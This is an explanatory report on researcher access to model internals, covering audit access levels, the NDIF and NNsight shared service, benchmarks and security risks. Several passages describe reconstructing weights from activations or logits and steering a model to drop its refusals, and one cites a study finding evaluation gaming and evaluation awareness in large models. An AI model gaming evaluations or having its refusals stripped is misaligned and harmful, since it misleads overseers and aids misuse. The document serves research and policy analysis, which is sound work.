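Interventions cost more than probing because the model has to run again after each edit. The cabinet sentence has five tokens, so patching every token at each of the 126 layers would take 630 runs. Gradients offer a shortcut. If D is again the logit gap between "are" and "is", and the patch replaces a with b, then

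change in D ≈ (gradient of D with respect to a) · (b − a).

Researchers can get this estimate for every layer and token from one run on each sentence and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. The estimate assumes that D changes linearly between a and b, so researchers should confirm the largest effects with real patches.

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, three times as many as running the model. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B for one pass over the same 10,000 texts would therefore take only three times as much arithmetic as collecting the activations, and memory is the greater obstacle. Pretraining takes far more computing because it uses far more text. Every trillion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, 600,000 times as many as collecting the activations, and repeating the run with another seed would double the total. Few organisations could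 afford a controlled pretraining experiment on this scale, which is why released checkpoints and families of small models such as Pythia are useful.

### Access for auditors of closed models

An outsider can't probe a closed model without its developer's help, however much computing they have. Developers have given some access to outside evaluators, who test for dangerous capabilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it in detail. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each including everything in the level before.

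| Level | Access to the model | Experiments it allows |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Text in and out, written reasoning, checkpoints, versions without training to refuse harmful requests, safety filters switched off | Behavioural tests, including at different stages of training |
| AL2 | Token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, the safety filters' responses | Detectors that use answer probabilities; some fine-tuning experiments |
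| AL3 | Activations, gradients, all logits, fine-tuning with the evaluator's own objective, direct access to the safety filters | Probing, steering and patching |

Higher levels also include more information about the training data, safeguards and internal test results. Charnock and colleagues believe the EU code requires at least AL1, but acknowledge that others may interpret it differently. They also think developers can already provide AL2.

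An evaluator with AL2 access still couldn't train a probe. Charnock and colleagues count observing activations as "grey-box" access, the intermediate category on which AL2 draws, but they don't include activations in their list for AL2. This omission matters less for some audits. On Hollinsworth and colleagues' model organisms, for example, answer probabilities worked about as well as a probe, and an evaluator with AL2 access could use them.

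Charnock and colleagues argue that AL3 would probably give the most accurate risk assessments. They cite experiments on open-weight models in which altering the internals revealed harmful behaviour that prompting alone had not. These results are a good reason to try the same methods on closed models, but they don't show how often the methods would change an auditor's conclusion.

Deeper access is also of limited use without enough time. The EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. An auditor could easily spend that whole week building and testing a probe.

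Most of the documented offers of access concern behaviour and safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK and US government institutes several versions of their safety classifiers and details of known weaknesses. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets vetted security researchers use models that refuse fewer requests. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) notes that the programme doesn't cover other kinds of testing. It reports no shared international standard for outside access as of May 2026 and describes developers' decisions as ad hoc.

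### Security risks

Developers worry that access to internals could help someone copy a model. Even logits can reveal the width of a model's residual stream. In Pythia-1b, the output matrix turns a list of 2,048 numbers into about 50,000 logits, so every list of logits is a combination of the matrix's 2,048 columns. Someone who collected 3,000 complete lists from different prompts would find that at most 2,048 were linearly independent, and could infer the width from that.

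Activations can reveal much more about a model's weights. An outsider who sees both the input x and the output Wx of a matrix W with 2,048 columns can solve for W from 2,048 pairs whose inputs are linearly independent. Bucknall and Trager warn that comprehensive access to activations would let someone approximate a model's weights. A probe needs far less access. It can use activations from one middle layer without the matching inputs to that layer's matrices, and a developer that returns only the probe's scores reveals even less.

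Hurel and colleagues at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, rated such risks with a taskforce of evaluators, security specialists and developers. Google supported the project, which drew on 39 experts and three workshops. Their risk categories include theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, bypassing its safeguards, accidental leaks, stolen login details, and access that continues after it should have ended.

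| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering with it | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and token probabilities | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that changing internals is the riskiest kind of access. They describe their risk ratings as indicative, and the categories are too broad for the experiments in this field. "Reading internals" covers downloading the weights and recording activations, but its high rating for theft risk rests mainly on the weights. "Changing internals" covers permanent changes to the weights and temporary changes to activations. An evaluator who altered the stored weights could plant a hidden flaw that affected later users. Patching can't do this because it changes one run and leaves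 the weights as they were. Steering could still make the model answer a dangerous request during a run. Developers could reasonably set looser rules for temporary edits than for access to the weights.

According to Hurel and colleagues, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers greatly reduces this risk. Hurel and colleagues also recommend secure computing environments that block exports, logs of each session, and login details that expire automatically. Charnock and colleagues add non-disclosure agreements and on-site work. These measures take staff time, which may be a more ordinary reason for developers to refuse access.

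### Suspended accounts and changing versions

Researchers who use only a model's public service could lose their accounts or face legal risks. Harrington and Vermeulen reviewed the policies of six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and interviewed researchers. Testing whether a model will help with a crime can look like an attempt to commit one, so a developer enforcing its terms of service could suspend or close the researcher's account. Few of the developers offered an adequate appeal. Some promised not to pursue people who report flaws in good faith (a "safe harbour"), but Harrington and Vermeulen judged that legal risks might still discourage research.

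They also found that most developers did not make clear enough which version of a model, and which extra filters, a user was getting. Suppose one group finds harmful answers to 14 per cent of its prompts in March, and another finds 9 per cent in June using the same prompts. The second group may have failed to replicate the result, or the developer may have changed the model or added a filter since March. If the March version is no longer available, nobody can find out which happened.

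Changing versions would be an even greater problem for probes, because a probe is trained on the activations of one set of weights. Further training can move or rotate the direction the probe relies on, even if the model's answers barely change. A service that offered activations would therefore have to keep old versions running, as Bucknall and Trager recommend for research services in general.

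### Auditors and academics

An auditor has to test the model a developer is about to release, because results from a similar open-weight model can't establish whether this one is safe. The auditor needs access before release, versions of the model with the safeguards removed, and information about the developer's own tests. Auditors can often accept confidentiality, since they can report their conclusions without publishing the details. Their access can end when the audit does.

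Academics more often want to know how language models work in general, and many can use an open-weight model instead. They need versions that stay available for years, groups of models that differ in only one respect, and the freedom to publish enough detail for others to repeat the work. Bucknall and Trager acknowledge that conditions on sharing sensitive information could limit what researchers publish. A secure room at a developer's office may therefore be of little use to a doctoral student, even if it suits an auditor.

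Academics need closed models when the behaviour they study is missing from open ones, or when they want to check a developer's published claim, such as Anthropic's figures for how often Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test. In these cases the developer decides who may investigate its product. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that developers can favour research that matches their priorities or poses less of a commercial threat, and recommend an access programme run by an independent intermediary. Bucknall and Trager suggest a smaller change, in which a board separate from the company's own research would judge each application.

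## Shared services for work on model internals, and the case for them

Academics who study open-weight models don't need the developer's permission, but a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eleven processors with 80 GB of memory each. A shared service loads such a model once and lets many researchers read and change its activations over the internet. The best-known public example is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University in Boston runs with a grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how the service works and introduces NNsight, the free software library researchers use to write experiments for it.

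### From a researcher's code to a result

Most researchers build and run neural networks with PyTorch, a Python library. To change an activation in plain PyTorch, they write a hook, a small function that PyTorch calls when the model reaches a given layer. They must then run the model as well. With NNsight, they write the change as if the activation already existed, and NNsight records the instructions so that another machine can carry them out later.

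One example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues gives Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the". It sets three units in the feed-forward part of one layer to 10 at the last token, and the model then predicts "lie". The change takes three lines of code, and a setting in one of them sends the experiment to NDIF instead of running it on the researcher's machine.

NNsight turns the recorded instructions into an intervention graph. The model's computation is also a graph, in which operations such as matrix multiplications take in values such as activations and produce new values. The intervention graph adds the researcher's operations and connects them to the model with getters, which take values from the model into the experiment, and setters, which put values from the experiment back into the model.

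Suppose a model computes h = 2x and then y = h + 1, so an input of 3 gives h = 6 and y = 7. Halving h requires a getter for h, the operation h′ = h / 2, and a setter that passes h′ to the next step in place of h. The model then computes y = 3 + 1 = 4. The experiment can't use y to calculate h′, because y depends on h′ and intervention graphs must not contain cycles. An edit can therefore only use values that the model has already computed, so copying a late activation into an early layer takes two runs. A researcher can send both runs to the server in a single request called a session.

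For the cabinet sentences, a getter would read the residual stream at "keys" in the plural sentence, and a setter would overwrite the stream at "key" in the singular sentence with that value. Another getter would read the final logits. The experiment would subtract the logit of "is" from the logit of "are" on the server, which would then need to return only that difference.

In the system that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF, which queues it for the requested model, already loaded in memory. If the model is too large for one processor, each processor holds a slice of the weights and receives a copy of the whole graph. When the run reaches an activation the experiment uses, the processors assemble the complete activation, apply the researcher's operations and divide the result again. NDIF stores the values the researcher marked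 for saving, and NNsight downloads them into the researcher's program.

For large models, the choice of what to save greatly affects download time. At 60 MB per second, the 330 MB of activations for a single-layer probe on 10,000 texts would take about 6 seconds to download, while the 20 TB needed for every token at every layer would take almost four days. Researchers can also train a probe on the server and download only the probe, which for a linear probe on Llama 3.1 405B consists of 16,384 weights and a constant. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues provide sample code for training on the server.

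### Keeping users apart

Many people can use one copy of a model only if nobody's experiment affects anybody else's results. NDIF therefore doesn't let users change the weights. A researcher can still get the effect of different weights during a run. If a matrix W turns an input x into Wx, then

(W + BA)x = Wx + BAx,

so adding BAx to the output has the same effect as replacing W with W + BA. The addition ends with the request, and the next user's run starts from W again.

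The server also accepts only operations on a fixed whitelist and runs requests for the same model one at a time. NDIF authorises users individually and tracks how much computing each one uses. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues planned a faster version that would process several users' texts in one run while giving each experiment access only to its own texts.

In a January 2026 update to NNsight (2026), the developers began sending experiments to the server as source code, so the researcher's version of Python no longer has to match the server's. NNsight's documentation now includes a whitelist of Python modules. Source code can express more than a graph of approved operations, so keeping users separate may now depend more on how strictly the server limits what that code can do.

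### What the benchmarks measured

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with a cluster node, a single powerful computer that one researcher had reserved, by timing activation patching on a batch of 32 sentences with Meta's OPT models. The table gives some of their results in seconds.

| Weights in the model | Setup, reserved node | Patching, reserved node | Setup, NDIF | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
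| 125 million | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.24 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| 13 billion | 5.97 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| 66 billion | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 |

On the reserved node, setup time grew almost in proportion to model size, because the researcher had to load the weights. On NDIF it stayed below half a second. Patching itself was 0.3 to 0.9 seconds slower on NDIF for every model, because the request and the result have to travel over the network. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe this delay as roughly constant.

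They report that NDIF saves time for models with about 3 billion weights or more. This can't refer to patching alone, which was always slower. If setup and one patching run both count, NDIF was already ahead at 1.3 billion weights, with 1.04 seconds against 1.31. The advantage also depends on how many runs the researcher needs. For the 66-billion-weight model, n runs take

23.70 + 1.89n seconds on the reserved node and 0.42 + 2.74n seconds on NDIF,

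so the reserved node is faster from the 28th run onwards. Sending many runs in one session would reduce NDIF's disadvantage. Still, saving 23 seconds of loading time is a minor benefit, and the more important one is that the researcher doesn't have to reserve a node at all.

The comparison also leaves out waiting time. A researcher may wait hours for a cluster node, or queue behind other users on NDIF. In a separate test, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated up to 100 people requesting activations from Llama 3.1 8B at the same time. The median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, as expected when requests run one after another, and response times became less predictable.

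They also tested Petals, which spreads a model's layers over computers that volunteers contribute. Petals can return the residual stream between layers, but the researcher's own computer then has to edit it and send it back. For 32 sentences of 20 tokens in a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B, the stream after one layer takes up

32 × 20 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 21 MB.

At 60 MB per second, downloading a layer's activations and sending them back adds 0.7 seconds for each edited layer. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran private copies of Petals and NDIF on the same single-processor server, over a connection of about that speed. Ordinary runs took a similar time on both, but patching was much faster on NDIF because the edits happened on the server. Because the test used only one server, it didn't include the delays between volunteers' computers, which would probably make Petals slower.

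### Other ways to run the experiments

US academics can apply for time on national computing clusters such as Delta, at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. ACCESS, the programme that allocates the time, counts an hour on one of Delta's H200 processors as three hours on an older A100. A node with eight H200s therefore uses up 24 A100-hours every hour, even while the researcher is fixing code or thinking about results. In return, the researcher can run any experiment that fits on the node, including one that changes the weights.

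Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, also lets researchers inspect and edit large models on a remote cluster. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, it accepts arbitrary code, which makes it unsafe for several people to share a copy of a model. Ten researchers using separate copies of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would need at least 110 processors, compared with eleven if they shared a copy. Garçon gives its users more freedom, but only Anthropic's researchers can use it.

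The European Deep Inference Fabric, eDIF, follows NDIF's design and runs NNsight experiments on a cluster at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. It began as a feasibility study, with a pilot for 16 researchers in 2025. Tinker is a commercial fine-tuning service from the US company Thinking Machines Lab. Users choose the data and write the training procedure, and Tinker trains LoRA matrices for an open-weight model on its own processors. It returns token probabilities and the trained matrices, but not activations.

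*vLLM-Lens* describes a tool that adds probing and steering to vLLM, a program for running language models quickly. The tool is for researchers who have their own hardware, and was released through a UK government code repository. Its developers used it to test three lie-detection probes on 371 examples with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with a trillion weights. The test took less than five minutes on four nodes with four H100 processors each.

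In tests by vLLM-Lens's developers, the tool collected activations from a 30-billion-parameter model 10.6 times as fast as the version of NNsight then built on vLLM. The developers ran the tests on the cluster for which they had tuned vLLM-Lens, and they expected a new version of NNsight to close most of the gap. They also found intervention graphs hard to debug. However, vLLM-Lens works only with the residual stream, and its developers suggest NNsight for some other experiments.

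| Service or tool | Where the model runs | Do users share a copy? | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster time | Nodes reserved for one researcher | No | Any experiment that fits |
| NDIF and eDIF | An academic cluster | Yes | Reading and changing activations |
| Petals | Volunteers' computers | Yes | Ordinary runs |
| Garçon | Anthropic's cluster | No | Any experiment by Anthropic's staff |
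| Tinker | The company's processors | Yes | Fine-tuning with LoRA |
| vLLM-Lens | The researcher's own hardware | Depends on the owner | Probing and steering very large models |

### What NDIF offers now

NDIF's *The Fabric* describes a service that runs on part of Delta, including H200 and A40 nodes. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* (2026) instead names DeltaAI, a newer cluster at the same centre. According to NCSA's *Delta*, Delta has eight H200 nodes, each with eight 141 GB processors. NCSA's *Delta Hardware and Network* lists 100 A40 nodes, each with four 48 GB processors. NDIF owns only some of these nodes. An unofficial copy of its home page from June 2026 puts its share at one H200 node and six A40 nodes, but its official pages don't confirm this.

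If that is right, NDIF has 8 × 141 = 1,128 GB of processor memory on the H200 node and 6 × 4 × 48 = 1,152 GB on the A40 nodes. The H200 node matters most for large models, because processors within a node exchange data much faster than processors in different nodes. AIwire (2024) reported that NCSA planned to use extra NSF money for nodes with more than a terabyte of processor memory, partly for research on language models.

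NDIF's *Get Started* lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and versions of DeepSeek-R1 among the models on offer. NDIF also advertises Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and an image generator, and researchers can request other models, including training checkpoints. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, so the largest models NDIF advertises are well behind the newest open ones.

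The number of people who use the service is harder to establish. NDIF claims more than 100 universities and laboratories and more than 1,000 research citations, and separately lists 32 papers that used NDIF. The citations may include many papers whose authors ran NNsight on their own machines, since the same code works on a laptop, according to PyPI's *nnsight*. The 32 papers are therefore better evidence of what the shared hardware has contributed, though they don't show how many of the experiments required it.

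### Whether trillion-weight models would fit

GMI Cloud's *Prime Inference* lists DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion weights, and NRP's *Available Models* lists GLM-5 with 744 billion. NDIF's H200 node would have 1,128 GB of memory for the weights and the text being processed.

| Model | 2 bytes per weight | 1 byte per weight | Half a byte per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | 405 GB | 203 GB |
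| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion) | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB |
| GLM-5 (744 billion) | 1,488 GB | 744 GB | 372 GB |
| Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion) | 3,200 GB | 1,600 GB | 800 GB |

A trillion-weight model would fit on the node at one byte per weight, but with only 128 GB left for everything else. DeepSeek V4 Pro would fit only at half a byte per weight. At two bytes per weight, Kimi K2.5 would need two nodes and DeepSeek V4 Pro three. Delta's eight H200 nodes have about 9,000 GB of memory in total, so the cluster could host these models, but NDIF would need a larger share of it. Rounding the weights to fewer bytes isn't a problem if the developer released the model in that format.

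Any of these models would also take up most or all of the H200 node, so NDIF would have to remove one to load another. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues needed 44 seconds to load the 140 GB of Llama 3.1 70B, and at that speed 1,000 GB would take more than five minutes. The unofficial copy of NDIF's home page labels Llama 3.1 8B and 70B "hot" but Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1 "warm", which suggests that the largest models aren't always ready for use. Researchers may therefore wait least for the models they could most easily run themselves.

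Software is an obstacle as well as memory. The developers of vLLM-Lens built it partly because the alternatives didn't support the newest large models, couldn't spread a model over several nodes or were too slow. But academic institutions can evidently run models of this size. The National Research Platform (NRP), a computing network for US universities, lists GLM-5 and a trillion-weight Kimi model among the models it is testing.

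### The case for a shared service

Bau, who directs NDIF and so has an interest in the conclusion, sets out much of the case for shared services in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (2024). The following argument combines his case with that of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues. Probes and interventions require access to a model's internals, which commercial services don't provide. Some capabilities appear only in the largest models, so findings from small models may not apply to them. Few academics can host a model with more than about 100 billion weights, because of the hardware and engineering required. If they share a copy, each experiment costs much less.

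Suppose 20 researchers each need ten minutes of computing on Llama 3.1 405B during an eight-hour day. If each reserves an H200 node for the day, they use 160 node-hours. Their experiments need only 200 minutes in total, so they could share one node and use 8 node-hours. At ACCESS's rates, sharing would reduce their total use from 3,840 A100-hours to 192.

The saving depends on people using the model briefly and at different times. Processing 10,000 texts of 500 tokens with this model takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. On a node that performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, the job takes more than half an hour, and everyone else has to wait unless the service splits it up. A researcher who keeps a node busy all day saves nothing by sharing it. A shared service is therefore most economical for the many short experiments that people run while developing an idea.

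Sharing also saves engineering work, because otherwise every group studying a very large model has to learn how to divide it among processors and make its own experiments work with the divided model. However, a good free tool can solve much of this problem without shared hardware, as vLLM-Lens does for people who have a cluster. The US government also gives academics computing time in other ways. NSF reports that its National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) has supported more than 600 research teams since 2024, and NDIF itself uses NAIRR resources. The alternative to NDIF is therefore often cluster time and good software, and NDIF's advantage over that is smaller than its advantage over no access at all.

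### A survey of 184 papers

To support their case, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed which models researchers study. They took the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of interpretability and removed those published before 2019, those without experiments on models, and those that used only closed models, custom models or models other than transformers. This left 184 papers. For each paper, they recorded the largest model and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores 25 per cent.

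Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent used models that scored below 40 per cent. More capable open-weight models had come out by then, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering and infrastructure may also have held researchers back.

The survey is good evidence that many researchers studied weak models, but it provides little evidence of why. A better model didn't have to be large. Mistral 7B, released in September 2023, scored about 60 per cent on MMLU and needs roughly 15 GB of memory at two bytes per weight. A group that could afford a single 80 GB processor could therefore have studied a model well above the 40 per cent line. The cost of hosting Llama 3.1 405B can't explain that group's choice of GPT-2.

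Researchers also had good reasons to choose small models. Many earlier results on GPT-2 are available for comparison, Pythia comes with training checkpoints, and experiments on a small model finish quickly. Some of the experiments in the 2023 papers must have begun before the better models existed.

The sample and the scores have weaknesses too. The papers come from the references of one review, which may favour influential methods over recent applications. Some models, mostly BERT-type models, had no MMLU score, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues estimated one from models of similar size. They also found that the median size of newly released open models was 2.7 times that of the models in the papers in 2019 and 2020, and 10.3 times in 2024, which they describe as a growing gap. But the ratio varied from 4.8 to 67.7 in the years between, so it didn't grow steadily.

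Bucknall and Trager's interviews are more direct evidence that access affects which projects researchers choose, but they covered only 12 people and concerned closed models. A better test would follow research groups before and after they receive free access to a large model. If most continued to use small ones, the gap would mainly reflect their preferences. Until someone does this, lack of access convincingly explains the shortage of work on models with hundreds of billions of weights, but not the popularity of models that are weaker than others of the same size.

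### Whether small models are enough

Small models are enough for some questions. Schiffman's direction for subject-verb agreement appeared in GPT-2 as well as in much larger models, so a researcher asking whether such a direction exists would lose little by studying GPT-2. The Othello experiments were informative partly because the network was small and did only one thing.

Other findings change with size. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, probes trained on plain answers performed worse on other styles in the 27-billion-weight Gemma model than in any smaller one. Someone who tested only the smaller models would have overestimated how well the probes work on the largest. The developers of vLLM-Lens cite a 2026 study by Read and colleagues that found evaluation gaming in GLM-5 and evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.5, but did not find the same behaviour in smaller models. To study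 the internal causes of a behaviour, researchers need access to a model that shows it.

These examples support using both small and large models. NDIF recommends developing an experiment on a small model on one's own computer, then running the same code remotely on a large one. The examples also show why the service has to keep up with new releases. A model with 27 or 70 billion weights fits on one or two processors, so many groups can study it without NDIF. Read and colleagues found the behaviour they reported in two much larger models, with about 750 billion and a trillion weights, and NDIF advertises neither.

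### Retraining and closed models

NDIF is mainly a service for inference, or running finished models, but its users can do some training by adding LoRA matrices to a layer's output without changing the shared weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues provide sample code that trains such matrices for one layer of Llama 3.1 70B. In principle, a researcher could also remove a subspace from the activations at each training step, as Nadaf did in his experiment on emergent misalignment. But long training jobs would hold up other users, and full fine-tuning is impossible because it would change the model for everyone.

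A researcher could train a model organism with Tinker, download the LoRA matrices and examine the result with NNsight. Neither Tinker nor NDIF is suitable for pretraining a model several times with different seeds or data. The most useful shared resource for those experiments is a published set of checkpoints, such as Pythia's, which one group pays for and everyone can use. Arguments for shared infrastructure based on probing and patching therefore don't automatically justify NDIF for training experiments.

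NDIF also can't give researchers access to the internals of Claude or GPT-4. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge this and encourage companies to offer the same kind of access to their own models. Bau proposes that neutral organisations could host closed models so that researchers could examine them without receiving the weights.

A company would worry about theft, because getters and setters give users the inputs and outputs from which they could work out the weights. Bau proposes limiting how much data can leave the service, since a thief would have to download at least as many numbers as the model has weights. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2,000 GB, so copying them would take 200 days under a limit of 10 GB per day across all users. Bau argues that a vigilant host would notice the attempt, because most legitimate experiments need to download very little.

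This is a reasonable defence against copying the exact weights. A thief who accepted less precise weights could finish sooner, and the limit would do little to stop someone from training a rival model on the original's answers. Developers would also still decide whether to take part. For now, NDIF helps academics who lack computing power, but it doesn't give them access to models whose developers haven't permitted it.

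### Eligibility and misuse

According to *The Fabric*, NDIF's NSF-funded computing is limited to education and research users who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator, so many academics can't use it on their own. *Get Started* describes all the models as open for public use, so a researcher elsewhere would need to check before planning a project around the service. Anyone can download NNsight, but a researcher in Kenya or Brazil without a US partner would still have to find processors to run the models. eDIF may help some Europeans. The restriction is understandable because NDIF depends on a US grant, but it weakens the claim that the service opens up large models to academics in general.

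Open access to internals can also help people misuse a model. Someone who can't afford to run Llama 3.1 405B could use a shared service to steer it away from refusing dangerous requests. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues warn that their tools may help people exploit a model's vulnerabilities, and they urge users to behave responsibly. That appeal offers little protection by itself, but individual accounts offer more because NDIF can investigate suspicious activity and withdraw access. Harmful experiments would still be difficult to recognise, since a safety researcher and a criminal might both start by removing the direction that makes a model refuse.

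Bau argues that a hosted model is safer than a published one because the host can update or withdraw it. He cites Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people used to make sexual abuse images of children after its developer released the weights. The developer had no practical way to recall the copies. Bau's argument applies to models that exist only on the service, since withdrawing a published model such as Llama 3.1 from NDIF would not remove it from anyone else's computer.

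NDIF probably adds little risk for a model that people can already download, because a determined person can rent processors or alter a smaller model at home, without an account that records what they do. The risk would be greater with a closed model, because steering could bring out abilities that its developer had trained it not to use. A host would have to restrict edits to a closed model as well as downloads, so it could not give researchers the freedom that NDIF offers with open models.
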